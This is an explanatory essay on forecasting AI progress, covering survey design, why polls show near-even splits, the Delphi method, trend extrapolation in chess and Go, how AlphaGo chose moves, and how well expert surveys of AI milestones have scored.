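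A survey can also ask people directly whether they know the answer. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know.

Numbers still seem to be better than words for communicating probabilities. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared words, numbers and a combination of the two in an experiment with 1,202 participants. Participants interpreted probabilities more consistently and were less prone to the fifty-fifty blip when the format included numbers. Adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit.

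### The Brookings poll of 2018

In June 2018 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, polled 2,021 adult internet users about robots. Brookings reported in its headline that 52% "believe robots will perform most human activities in 30 years". The answers don't show the near-even split of opinion that this figure suggests.

| How likely it is that robots will be able to do most human activities in 30 years | Respondents |
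|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% |
| Somewhat likely | 33% |
| Not very likely | 23% |
| Don't know or no answer | 25% |

The 52% combines the first two rows, and most of it comes from people who chose "somewhat likely". More than half of the other 48% gave no opinion rather than disagreeing. A journalist could accurately report that 19% of respondents thought it very likely, that 52% thought it at least somewhat likely, or that 69% of those who gave an opinion thought it at least somewhat likely.

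The answer options may also have affected the result. There were two "likely" options but no "very unlikely" one, so a person who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 40%. "Somewhat likely" was the middle of the three real choices, so it may have attracted people without a strong view.

The headline also changed the forecast from what robots will be able to do to what they will actually do. The question was whether robots would have "advanced to the point where they can perform" most activities.

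The sample is large enough to keep random error to about two percentage points either way. The poll's main problems are the answer options and the headline.

Another question in the poll produced a near-even split, mainly because many people had no opinion. When asked whether the US government should set up a Federal Robotics Commission, 32% said yes and 29% said no. The largest group, 39%, didn't know, although Brookings described people as divided.

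### Different readings of the same question

In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed on a report that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind. Although they had approved the same wording, their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*.

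People who hold the same opinion can also give different answers if they interpret the question differently. Suppose 20 forecasters all give robots a 75% chance of beating a lower-division professional team by 2050 and a 25% chance of beating the world champions. A pollster asks them whether robots will "surpass humans at football" by then. If ten of them picture the lower-division team and ten the world champions, they will split 10–10, and their average probability will be 50%.

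A numerical forecast still has this problem if the event is unclear. Issues in Science and Technology notes that people who hear there is a 70% chance of rain understand the number, but are often unsure whether it refers to part of the day, part of the area, or the chance of measurable rain at the weather station. (In the United States, it is the chance at the station.) A participant in a forecasting contest about 2026 had the same difficulty with a question about an AI-created song, and gave estimates from about 5% to 80% depending on what counted as one.

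### The dispute over the 2025 scenario question

Even professional survey designers can lose track of what their respondents are estimating. In its first survey in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

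The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's report on the panel's first three surveys, originally presented these answers as probabilities, stating that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Two readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist who answers 50% for rapid progress may be certain that the panel will divide evenly. Another who gives the same answer may think it equally likely that everyone will choose rapid progress and that nobody will.

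The gap can be large. Let p be a forecaster's probability of rapid progress, a the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it even if it didn't. The expected share is then

S = pa + (1 − p)b.

Rearranging gives p = (S − b) / (a − b). If a is 90% and b is 20%, an expected share of 23% implies a probability of only about 4%. If a is 60% and b is zero, the same 23% implies a probability of 38%. The expected share equals the probability if the panel is sure to judge progress correctly and unanimously, but otherwise only by coincidence.

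The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report by early December 2025. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show how respondents understood the question. At least one superforecaster admitted answering as though it asked for a plain probability.

The institute sensibly asked about votes because anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts, even though people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. The institute also argued that the mistake affected one of 18 questions and did not undermine the report's main findings, and one of the critics acknowledged that this was a fair point.

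One reader also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, and respondents had no slower scenario to choose. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covered slower outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If people differ that much about today's AI, two respondents could give the same answer while expecting very different futures.

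In its 2026 question about artificial general intelligence, the institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that it exists. The answer is still a probability about the panel's opinion, but because the question fixes the required share, 50% can only mean an even chance of majority agreement, not an evenly divided panel.

### Two real camps

Sometimes the people in a divided group really do disagree. In October 2005, before a meeting about bird flu, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues asked experts how likely the virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. According to Issues in Science and Technology, most public health experts said about 10%, but a minority of them and the technology experts at the meeting gave higher figures.

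Averaging all the answers would have hidden this pattern and given the technology experts' opinions as much weight as those of people who studied the disease. According to the article, the technology experts most likely gave high figures because they saw how worried the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. But the health experts could be very worried about a 10% chance, because they expected the virus to kill about 15% of the people it infected.

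*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses two invented forecasters to illustrate one way of finding out what divides two camps in a survey. The first forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance, and expects annual economic growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The second gives it a 10% chance, and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Their overall growth forecasts are therefore 4.4% and about 2.8%. If the second forecaster adopted the first one's 40%, the second forecast would rise to about 3.8%, closing two thirds of the gap. The two therefore disagree mostly about how likely rapid progress is, and much less about how it would affect growth.

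The same method would work for football. Two camps might both give robots an 80% chance of beating the world champions by 2050 if a humanoid can play a full match at a professional's running speed by 2040, and a 10% chance if none can. But one camp is 90% sure that such a robot will exist by 2040, and the other gives it only a 20% chance. Their forecasts for 2050 are then 73% and 24%, which average just under 50%. They disagree only about whether the robot will exist by 2040, so they could settle most of their disagreement ten years before the match.

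### What happens when experts see one another's answers

Splits may shrink when respondents learn what others think. The Delphi method relies on this effect. Its organisers send experts a questionnaire, show them the combined results, and ask the same questions again.

Japan has used the method to forecast science and technology since 1971. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) examined a 2014 survey of 932 topics. In the first round, 4,309 experts took part, and 1,933 of them returned for the second a month later.

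In about half the topics, the forecast dates moved closer together, with the gap between the quartiles often narrowing to around five years. In about a fifth of the topics, the median date moved later, typically by two or three years. Experts who took part in both rounds changed fewer than one in five of their dates, but when they did, they moved towards the most common answer more than twice as often as away from it. They tended to make early dates later and late dates earlier.

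Part of the difference between the rounds could come from who dropped out. Only 45% of first-round respondents answered the second round, and their original answers differed from those of the dropouts by more than the overall results differed between rounds. However, Yokoo and Koshiba found that even among people who answered both rounds, the range of dates narrowed in 38% of topics for when a technology would work and in 48% for when people would be using it.

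When forecasters move towards each other's dates, they agree more, but their forecasts become more accurate on average only if the middle is roughly right. Suppose one forecaster expects a robot football victory in 2040 and another in 2060, and after seeing each other's dates they move to 2047 and 2053. If robots win in 2050, both errors shrink from 10 years to 3. If robots win in 2035, the errors change from 5 and 25 years to 12 and 18, so the average error stays at 15 years.

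It can also hide a correct minority opinion. Yokoo and Koshiba cite a survey held a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986. Some respondents had suggested that success might come early, but the combined forecast did not reflect their view. The organisers of the 2014 survey therefore based their main analysis on the first round, before the experts had seen one another's answers.

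Yokoo and Koshiba also report that about two thirds of the topics in Japan's first five surveys have come true, which they regard as a sign that the method is useful. This doesn't show that the second round helped. To find out, researchers would have to compare the dates forecast in each round with the actual dates. A second round should be more valuable if experts exchange reasons as well as numbers, since a good argument can move people towards the truth even when most of the group started out wrong.

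Convergence can also change the result of a yes-or-no poll without changing the median forecast. In the earlier example with a median of 2048, 55% answered yes to 2050 when the standard deviation was 15 years. With a standard deviation of five years, 66% would answer yes. If the standard deviation stayed at 15 years but the median moved three years later, as many did in Japan, the yes vote would fall to 47%.

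### Telling the causes apart

A few changes to a survey can show which cause is at work.

| Test | What the result suggests |
|---|---|
| Move the deadline | If the yes vote changes steadily, the original deadline was probably near the median. If it stays near half over several decades, there may be two camps with very different dates. |
| Ask for probabilities | If most answers lie between 40% and 60%, the yes-or-no format exaggerated the disagreement. |
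| Plot individual answers | Two clusters suggest two camps or two readings of the question. A spike at exactly 50% suggests that some people meant "don't know". |
| Fix the definition | If the split shrinks, people had been forecasting different events. |

The tests work best together. Two clusters on a plot look the same whether people disagree about robots or about the meaning of "professional", and only a clearer definition can distinguish between these explanations. Correcting for a small sample requires more respondents, whichever tests are used.

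The 55% football forecasts pass the second test because forecasters gave probabilities, so neither figure means that 55% of them expect a robot victory. For the forecast that RoboCup will announce a win before 2050, a related Metaculus question asks for the date, so readers can see the probability for other deadlines. The median in May 2025 was late 2044, close enough to 2050 to explain a figure slightly above 50%. The probabilities change with the deadline, which suggests that the forecasters were not all entering 50% to mean "don't know".

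The forecasts for a penalty shootout before 2035 look more like the result of two camps, or of forecasters reading the question in two ways. In October 2024, Metaculus showed a combined forecast of 75% and a range of 30% to 83%. If that range gives the quartiles, as it does on the site's date questions, a quarter of the forecasters were at 30% or below and half were at 75% or above.

A gap in the middle would also explain why the forecast was so unstable. For example, eight of 26 forecasters might say 30%, five 40%, six 75% and seven 83%. The median would be 57.5%, halfway between 40% and 75%. If three more people joined at 83%, the median would jump to 75%, with quartiles at 30% and 83%, although nobody had changed their mind. These invented forecasts closely match the actual rise from 57% to 75% as the number of forecasters went from 26 to 29. Other sets of answers could produce the same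 figures, especially as Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so only a plot of the individual forecasts could confirm the gap.

The Metaculus forecast had fallen to 55% by September 2026. Forecasters may have converged near 50%, or the median may have dropped back into the gap between the high and low forecasts. Specifying in the question whether the robot must also keep goal would help show whether forecasters disagree about robots or about the rules.

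The RoboCup poll was not a near-even split, since the whole 95% interval for the share predicting a robot win lies well below half. The yes-or-no problem also seems minor here, because Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues asked for a score. Members who thought the match too close to call could predict a draw. Those who backed the humans typically predicted a comfortable margin, so most of them probably put the chance of a robot win far below 50%.

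The same members, with the same views, might have split evenly over a later deadline. Suppose that each member's median date for a robot victory falls on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years, and that the eight who expected a robot win are those with dates before 2050. The median for the whole group would then be about 2062, or about 2075 if the standard deviation were 30 years. A poll about a match in one of those years could have led to a headline that roboticists are split.

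## What past forecasts about games show about the pace of progress

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion in a match forty years later. Two months after that match, in July 1997, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told the New York Times that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go, but they did it in about twenty.

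### The argument from trend

A forecaster who has a record of playing strength can extend it instead of guessing. Suppose that the best machine has a rating of M in year t₀ and gains r Elo points a year, while the best human has a rating of H. The machine should catch up in year

t = t₀ + (H − M) / r.

A machine rated 2400 that gains 45 points a year would catch a champion rated 2850 in ten years.

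The calculation assumes that machines improve at a steady rate that somebody has measured, that the best human stays at nearly the same level on the same scale, and that people keep putting effort into the game.

The premise about humans is the safest, at least in chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives Kasparov's rating as 2851 and the highest human rating on record as 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. That 31-point difference is less than chess programs gain in a year, and Carlsen may owe part of it to studying how computers play. Human running records also change slowly, whereas the record time for a humanoid robot over 100 m more than halved in about a year.

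The other two premises are false more often. Robot football has no rating to extrapolate, and a game that no lab cares about may show no progress for years.

### Chess

Simon and Newell had no measured rate of progress to work from when they predicted that a computer would become world chess champion. Simon (1998) recalled in an email that they made the prediction at an operations research meeting in 1957 and published it the following year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage, which says that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it. Simon and Newell based this on the speed of research and on what computers could already do. One designed electric motors, one composed music, one played draughts fairly well, and several could play basic chess.

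AI Impacts puts the best chess program of 1957 at a rating of about 800, a beginner's level. To reach Kasparov's rating of 2851 by 1967, as the prediction required, programs would have had to gain 205 points a year. Rybka 1.2 was the first to pass that rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, with 2902 in 2006. Programs had gained an average of about 43 points a year since 1957, roughly a fifth of the required rate.

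Nobody could have drawn this line in 1957, because drawing a line takes at least two measurements. The table shows what later forecasters could have predicted from the line, assuming that programs gained exactly 43 points every year and that each forecaster's estimate of the current rating was off by up to 100 points in either direction.

| Year of forecast | Program's rating on the line | Predicted year of passing 2851 |
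|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 1229 | 1995 to 2019 |
| 1977 | 1658 | 1999 to 2011 |
| 1987 | 2087 | 2001 to 2008 |
| 1997 | 2516 | 2002 to 2007 |

By 1967, forecasters could have extrapolated past progress in a straight line and seen that computers were decades away from the championship, but not how many decades. Twenty years later, they could have used the same method to predict the date to within a few years.

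Progress was less regular than this, and the starting point is uncertain. AI Impacts took the figure of 800 from an unsourced chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and other estimates for programs of the 1950s and 1960s go up to 1200. If 1200 is right for 1957, the average gain up to 2006 was only 35 points a year.

A fairer test is to extend the line beyond the data used to draw it. At 43 points a year from 2006, the best program would have been rated about 3503 in 2020. Its actual rating was 3558, little more than a year ahead of the line.

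In 1968, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie bet David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy, rated roughly 2300, won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program Chess 4.7. The straight line would also have been useful to McCarthy and Michie, since it has a program reaching 2300 in 1992. Deep Thought beat Levy three years earlier, in 1989. In The Register's *Robot footballers 'will beat Human Race first eleven by 2050'*, the RoboCup team manager Claude Sammut compares the bet to the 2050 goal and says that such programs took nearly 30 years, which is the time from the bet to Deep Blue.

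Deep Blue beat Kasparov about eight years before the line reaches his rating. Much of the difference is probably due to hardware, because the Swedish association tests programs on standard computers, whereas IBM built Deep Blue specially for chess. AI Impacts also notes that Deep Blue could have won the match without having the higher rating. A player rated 100 points lower would win a six-game match about 13% of the time if no games were drawn.

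*ComputerChess History*, written before Kasparov's defeat, said that humans would inevitably lose, though it might take "a few years." By then programs were close enough to the champion's level that a forecaster would be off by only a few years.

Chess programs' ratings have risen very steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the top program on the Swedish association's list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and treated the trend as linear. The most notable departure was in 2008, when the top program was four years ahead of the trend. Part of that jump came from faster computers, which the association introduced for its tests at the same time as a new version of Rybka took the lead.

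### What kept the line straight

Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) argues that chess ratings rose in a straight line while the inputs, computer speed and algorithms, improved exponentially. Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo should itself count as exponential improvement. In one sense it does, because every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 43 points a year therefore improves its odds by about 28% a year, or nearly twelvefold in a decade.

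The two descriptions are compatible, and the choice between them matters less for forecasting than the fact that the straight line depended on exponential growth in the inputs. If computers had stopped getting faster in 1980, programs would probably have improved more slowly, and a forecaster who looked only at ratings would have had no warning. If a company suddenly used a hundred times as much computing power, its program could jump ahead of the trend.

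Readers also objected that the graph left out AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AI Impacts estimates from a small chart with unclear labels that AlphaZero's rating was just below 3500 in 2017. The straight line gives about 3374 for that year, so AlphaZero was perhaps three years ahead of it.

### Go

Go programs improved slowly for decades. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 and finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. They took at least another 30 years to become better than the best humans.

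In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that a computer would need about ten more years to beat a top player. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016. Silver (2016) described a victory over a professional as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away".

But *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) collects several earlier forecasts that were much closer. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted they would surpass humans in four years, which was one year too early. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. At a meeting of game AI researchers around the same time, attendees generally agreed that a serious effort by a company such as Google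 could speed up progress.

That last forecast included a condition that Coulom's guess apparently lacked. Coulom knew as much about computer Go as anyone, but small teams had done most of the work until then. DeepMind assigned 15 to 20 people to AlphaGo and gave them far more computing power than any earlier Go project had used.

#### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and it is hard to judge who is ahead in the middle of a game. Earlier programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which explored possible continuations and evaluated a position by playing many fast, partly random games from it to the end.

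In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) kept the tree search but guided it with two kinds of neural network. A policy network, trained on games between strong human players, estimated how likely a strong player was to choose each move. A value network, trained on games the program had played against itself, estimated the chance of winning from a given position.

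At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result the search has found so far after that move, and u is a bonus proportional to

P / (1 + N),

where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that look good to the policy network. As it tries a move more often, the bonus shrinks and the results count for more. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played to the end.

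The policy network reduces the number of moves the program must consider, and the value network reduces how far ahead it must look. The result impressed researchers partly because neither idea is specific to Go.

#### How much came from hardware

Brundage argued that the new networks explained only part of the improvement. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on computers of many sizes. The smallest version, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and its rival Zen. The largest had 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. The underlying method was the same, but AlphaGo's rating rose from about 2200 for the smallest version to well over 3000 for the largest, or from amateur to professional level.

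Other Go programs had also begun to use neural networks. Facebook's program had risen by two or three amateur grades within a few months, with only one or two people working on it. Someone who followed these programs closely in late 2015 had reason to expect quick improvement, though perhaps not as large as AlphaGo's.

The day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Brundage published a forecast based on DeepMind's hardware tests. AlphaGo had two seconds per move in those tests, but would have about five minutes against Lee. Brundage extended the relationship between computing power and rating to that much thinking time and got a rating of around 3500, about the same as Lee's. DeepMind had also been improving the program since October, so Brundage gave it "a very good chance" of winning, and it won 4–1.

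The forecast depended on extra computing power helping as much at the top level as it had lower down. Brundage acknowledged that this might not hold, but defended the method by arguing that simple models often predict technology better than expert intuition does. One successful forecast can't establish that, but readers could see from the calculation which assumption they would have to dispute.

### Was AlphaGo a jump?

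AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures sudden progress by how many years ahead of the past trend a new result is. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. A new result of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate, made in five years, so it is a 95-year discontinuity. The researchers call a discontinuity of more than ten years substantial and one of more than a hundred years large.

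AI Impacts examined 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found substantial discontinuities in 20. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had none. Go is not among the completed cases, so the study doesn't establish whether AlphaGo was a jump. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts notes that it had also not checked a similar claim about AlphaZero's ability to play several games.

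Whether AlphaGo came early depends on which trend it is compared with. It arrived a year later than Yamashita's trend line from 2011 implied. Progress slowed for a few years after that, so a line drawn in early 2015 would have given a later date and made AlphaGo look early. The belief that victory was a decade away would put AlphaGo close to the ten-year threshold, but that belief was an opinion, not a measured trend. Brundage doubted that any careful extrapolation would have given ten years or more.

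Grace uses 2017 as the year Go programs surpassed humans, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. A newer version then won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. This is a lead of about 363 Elo points, so the newer version would be the favourite against Ke Jie even if the older one could beat him in only 12% of games.

A forecaster who looks only at the current record holder's trend can miss a coming jump from a different technology that is catching up. For example, Grace (2020) describes how ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't affect the record until one could fly far enough. Similarly, neural networks had been improving at other tasks for years before they affected the ratings of Go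 programs.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

The 2016 AI Impacts survey allows a broader test because it covered 32 tasks and its forecasts were not chosen for being famously wrong. *Forecasting AI Progress* compares some of these forecasts with what happened. Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University's Pluribus beat top poker players in July 2019, about two years before the survey respondents' median date. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020, more than thirteen years before the respondents' median date of late 2033.

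These two results suggest that the respondents were too pessimistic, but the errors depend heavily on how researchers combine the answers. The table gives three median dates from the same survey.

| Method | Poker | All Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone's curves | 2020 | 2025 |
| Take the median of the years people named | 2019 | 2026 |
| Take the median of the curves' parameters | Mid-2021 | Late 2033 |

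Zhang and colleagues used the last method. They took the gamma curves that describe each respondent's forecast, found the median of the shape parameter k and the median of the scale parameter θ separately, and drew one curve from those two medians. They cite evidence that this produces more accurate forecasts and reduces the influence of extreme answers.

Taking the median of each parameter separately can also give a date that most respondents would reject. Suppose three people's curves have k = 1 and θ = 8, k = 8 and θ = 1, and k = 5 and θ = 5. Their median dates are about 6, 8 and 23 years away. The median of both parameters is 5, so the combined forecast is 23 years, although two of the three people expected the event within about eight. Something similar may have happened with the Atari answers. The other two methods make the forecast five or six years late instead of thirteen, so part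 of the thirteen-year error comes from the method.

Zhang and colleagues count Agent57 as meeting the Atari milestone, but Rethink Priorities still judged it unmet in February 2023.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the number of milestones respondents expected with the number achieved. The expected number is the sum of the probabilities, so ten milestones with a 20% chance each add two to the total. The 2016 forecasts implied 3.92 milestones by January 2022, but only two had been achieved. By this measure respondents were too optimistic, even though both achieved milestones had come early. Looking only at achieved milestones leaves out those that were expected by then but not reached.

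The difference between the 3.92 tasks forecast and the two counted is not statistically significant, since the forecast's 95% interval ran from one to seven. The count of two may also be too low, because respondents estimated when a task would be feasible, while the researchers counted public achievements.

The researchers' 2019 survey asked when each milestone would be publicly achieved. Respondents expected 1.65 milestones to be met by January 2022, and only Atari was. DeepMind announced that result only five or six months after respondents had predicted that it would happen in 2024.

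### The Brier score

Rethink Priorities scored all 32 tasks as of February 2023. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability p that a forecaster gave each event and the outcome o:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n.

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

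The experts scored 0.21. They had expected about nine milestones to be met by then, and Rethink Priorities counted ten. Many of their probabilities were approximate, because the post's author rounded down to the nearest probability for which respondents had given a date. For example, if the median answers were 10% within three years and 50% within ten, he scored the forecast as 10%, even though the implied probability after five and a half years was clearly higher.

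The score was originally 0.19. It rose after the author changed his verdict on two tasks, StarCraft and having an AI explain its moves in a game. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, because experts had given that task a 50% chance, so the squared error is 0.25 whether or not it was achieved. The increase came entirely from the other task, which experts had given a 10% chance and he now counted as achieved. Counting Atari as achieved too would raise the score to about 0.24.

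The experts' score of 0.21 was only slightly better than the score of about 0.22 they would have got by giving every task the same 28% chance, or nine out of 32. Most of their success therefore came from getting the total roughly right, and they showed little ability to tell which tasks would come first. They still did better than chance at this, since randomly swapping their forecasts between tasks gave a score of 0.31.

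The same method gives a score of 0.10 for the eight game milestones and 0.25 for the other 24 tasks. The experts gave poker a 90% chance and were right. They gave Angry Birds, StarCraft and the 20-minute Atari task a 50% chance, and none was met. They gave the remaining four a 10% chance, and Rethink Priorities judged that these were also unmet. One of those four is another Atari task whose outcome is disputed. If it counts as achieved, the score for games doubles to 0.20, and the experts look about as good at forecasting games as they were overall, rather than very good.

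### The 2022 survey did worse

Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). He counted six milestones that the 2016 experts had forecast too early and six too late. A largely new group answered the same questions in 2022, and all nine milestones that Alexander counted as achieved came earlier than the group's median forecasts.

The count of nine early milestones and zero late ones is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. No milestone could have been late when Alexander graded the 2022 survey in 2023, because the earliest median date was 2024. But eight of the nine came so early that the experts had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then, which is a better reason to doubt the forecasts.

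Some of the milestones that respondents placed in the future had happened before the survey. The median respondent expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although Pluribus had won in 2019. Respondents may have assumed the question meant something harder than what Pluribus had done. But they also expected AI to need several more years for tasks that ChatGPT accomplished three months after the survey, and those tasks had not yet been done when they answered.

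Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds about right for a hard problem, whatever year it is. If so, their dates should move one year later for every year that passes. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for a typical task moved three years later, half the six years expected under this explanation.

The eight median dates for games moved one to eight years later, with a median shift of six years. Some had to move because they had already passed, but four had not. The date for all Atari games moved only from 2026 to 2027, while the date for Go with limited training moved from 2024 to 2032, and the dates for the 5 km race and for learning a new computer game moved from 2026 to 2032. It is therefore risky to treat survey dates for games as if they came from a measured trend.

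### Learning unfamiliar games

Progress on that last task, learning a new computer game, became easier to measure in March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark made up of small games without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what each action does and how to win. At launch, the foundation reported that people could solve all of the games, while leading AI models scored under 1%.

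By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the perfect score, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

A forecaster in March had only scores near zero, and extrapolating a straight line from them would have been useless. Scores on the benchmark also depend heavily on the conditions, since changing the setup added almost 30 points to the same model's score.

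ARC-AGI-3 tests an ability similar to the one in the survey milestone, but it uses games made for the test, while the milestone requires a randomly selected game. That could be a fast shooting game or a long strategy game with complicated menus, so the AI might have to keep up with the action as well as work out the rules. The ARC-AGI-3 scores also don't show whether a model learned a game within the ten minutes the milestone allows.

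The benchmark doesn't meet the milestone, but it makes the 2016 respondents' forecast of 2028 look reasonable and the 2022 respondents' forecast of 2032 look late.

### Errors in both directions

The table updates the record for the eight game milestones, using the 2016 dates that come from averaging everyone's forecast curves. Rethink Priorities gave the verdicts for four of the milestones in February 2023.

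| Milestone | 2016 median date | Status | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 2019 | Unmet in February 2023 | Too early, unless labs simply didn't try |
| World Series of Poker | 2020 | Achieved in July 2019 | About right |
| StarCraft 2 from video | 2022 | Unmet in February 2023, but disputed | Slightly early or about right |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2023 | Unmet in February 2023 | Too soon to judge at that date |
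| All Atari games | 2025 | Achieved in March 2020, but disputed | Five years late, if Agent57 counts |
| New computer game in ten minutes | 2028 | Similar ability shown in 2026 | Still open |
| 5 km race on two legs | 2028 | Very probably feasible by April 2026 | About two years late |
| Go with human-level practice | 2034 | Unmet in February 2023 | Still open |

Outside games, the largest forecasting error so far is probably in mathematics. In 2016 the median respondent expected that AI would not prove theorems worthy of top journals until 2066. In November 2026 a committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, as Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

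One-year forecasts of measures with recent scores have been more accurate, but they have also missed in both directions. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions of AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast was almost exact for a test of very hard mathematics (40% against an actual 40.7%), too high for a programming test (88% against 80.9%), and too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). One apparent reason for the low cybersecurity forecast was that some forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend.

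The best-known forecasts are a poor guide to how large forecasting errors usually are. People still quote Simon and Newell because they were so wrong, while few remember Yamashita, who was only a year off. The famous examples also suggest correcting forecasts in opposite directions, since forecasters were far too optimistic about chess and far too pessimistic about Go.

Rethink Priorities tested whether scaling all of the 2016 experts' timelines by the same factor would have made their forecasts more accurate. Their Brier score would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything to come 1.5 times sooner.

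For the eight games alone, though, later dates would have been more accurate. Waits 1.5 times as long would have scored 0.04, where lower is better, compared with 0.10 for the actual forecasts and 0.17 for the shorter waits. By 2023 the experts had been too optimistic about games and too pessimistic about language and programming, and these errors largely cancelled out in the overall score. Three years later, a forecaster who had corrected for that optimism by predicting later dates for every game would have been further off on the 5 km race.

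## Whether physical games are harder for machines than strategic ones

Computers already beat the best humans at chess and Go, but not at football. Forecasters who expect machines to take much longer to master sport than board games can argue that perception and movement are harder to engineer than reasoning, that practice in the real world is slow and breaks machines, and that robot hardware improves more slowly than software. Contact sports such as football also raise problems of safety, energy and teamwork.

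Results since 2023 have badly weakened the argument about practice. They have weakened the argument about contact sports much less, because no robot has yet played a contact sport against serious human opponents.

### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists call the difficulty of perception and movement Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

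Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving well for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how much computation they require. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people aren't very good at it. A chess program therefore competes against a weaker human skill than a tennis robot does.

But evolved skill is limited by slow nerves. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) put the delay between sensing and acting at about 220 milliseconds for expert drone pilots and 40 for their racing drone, Swift. Engineers can also give a machine more cameras than a person has eyes and put them wherever the view is best.

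Moravec was also writing about general abilities. A one-year-old can recognise a parent, crawl over a cushion and pick up a spoon, while a table tennis robot only has to play table tennis. The paradox could therefore hold for household robots and still be a poor guide to when a machine will win at a particular sport.

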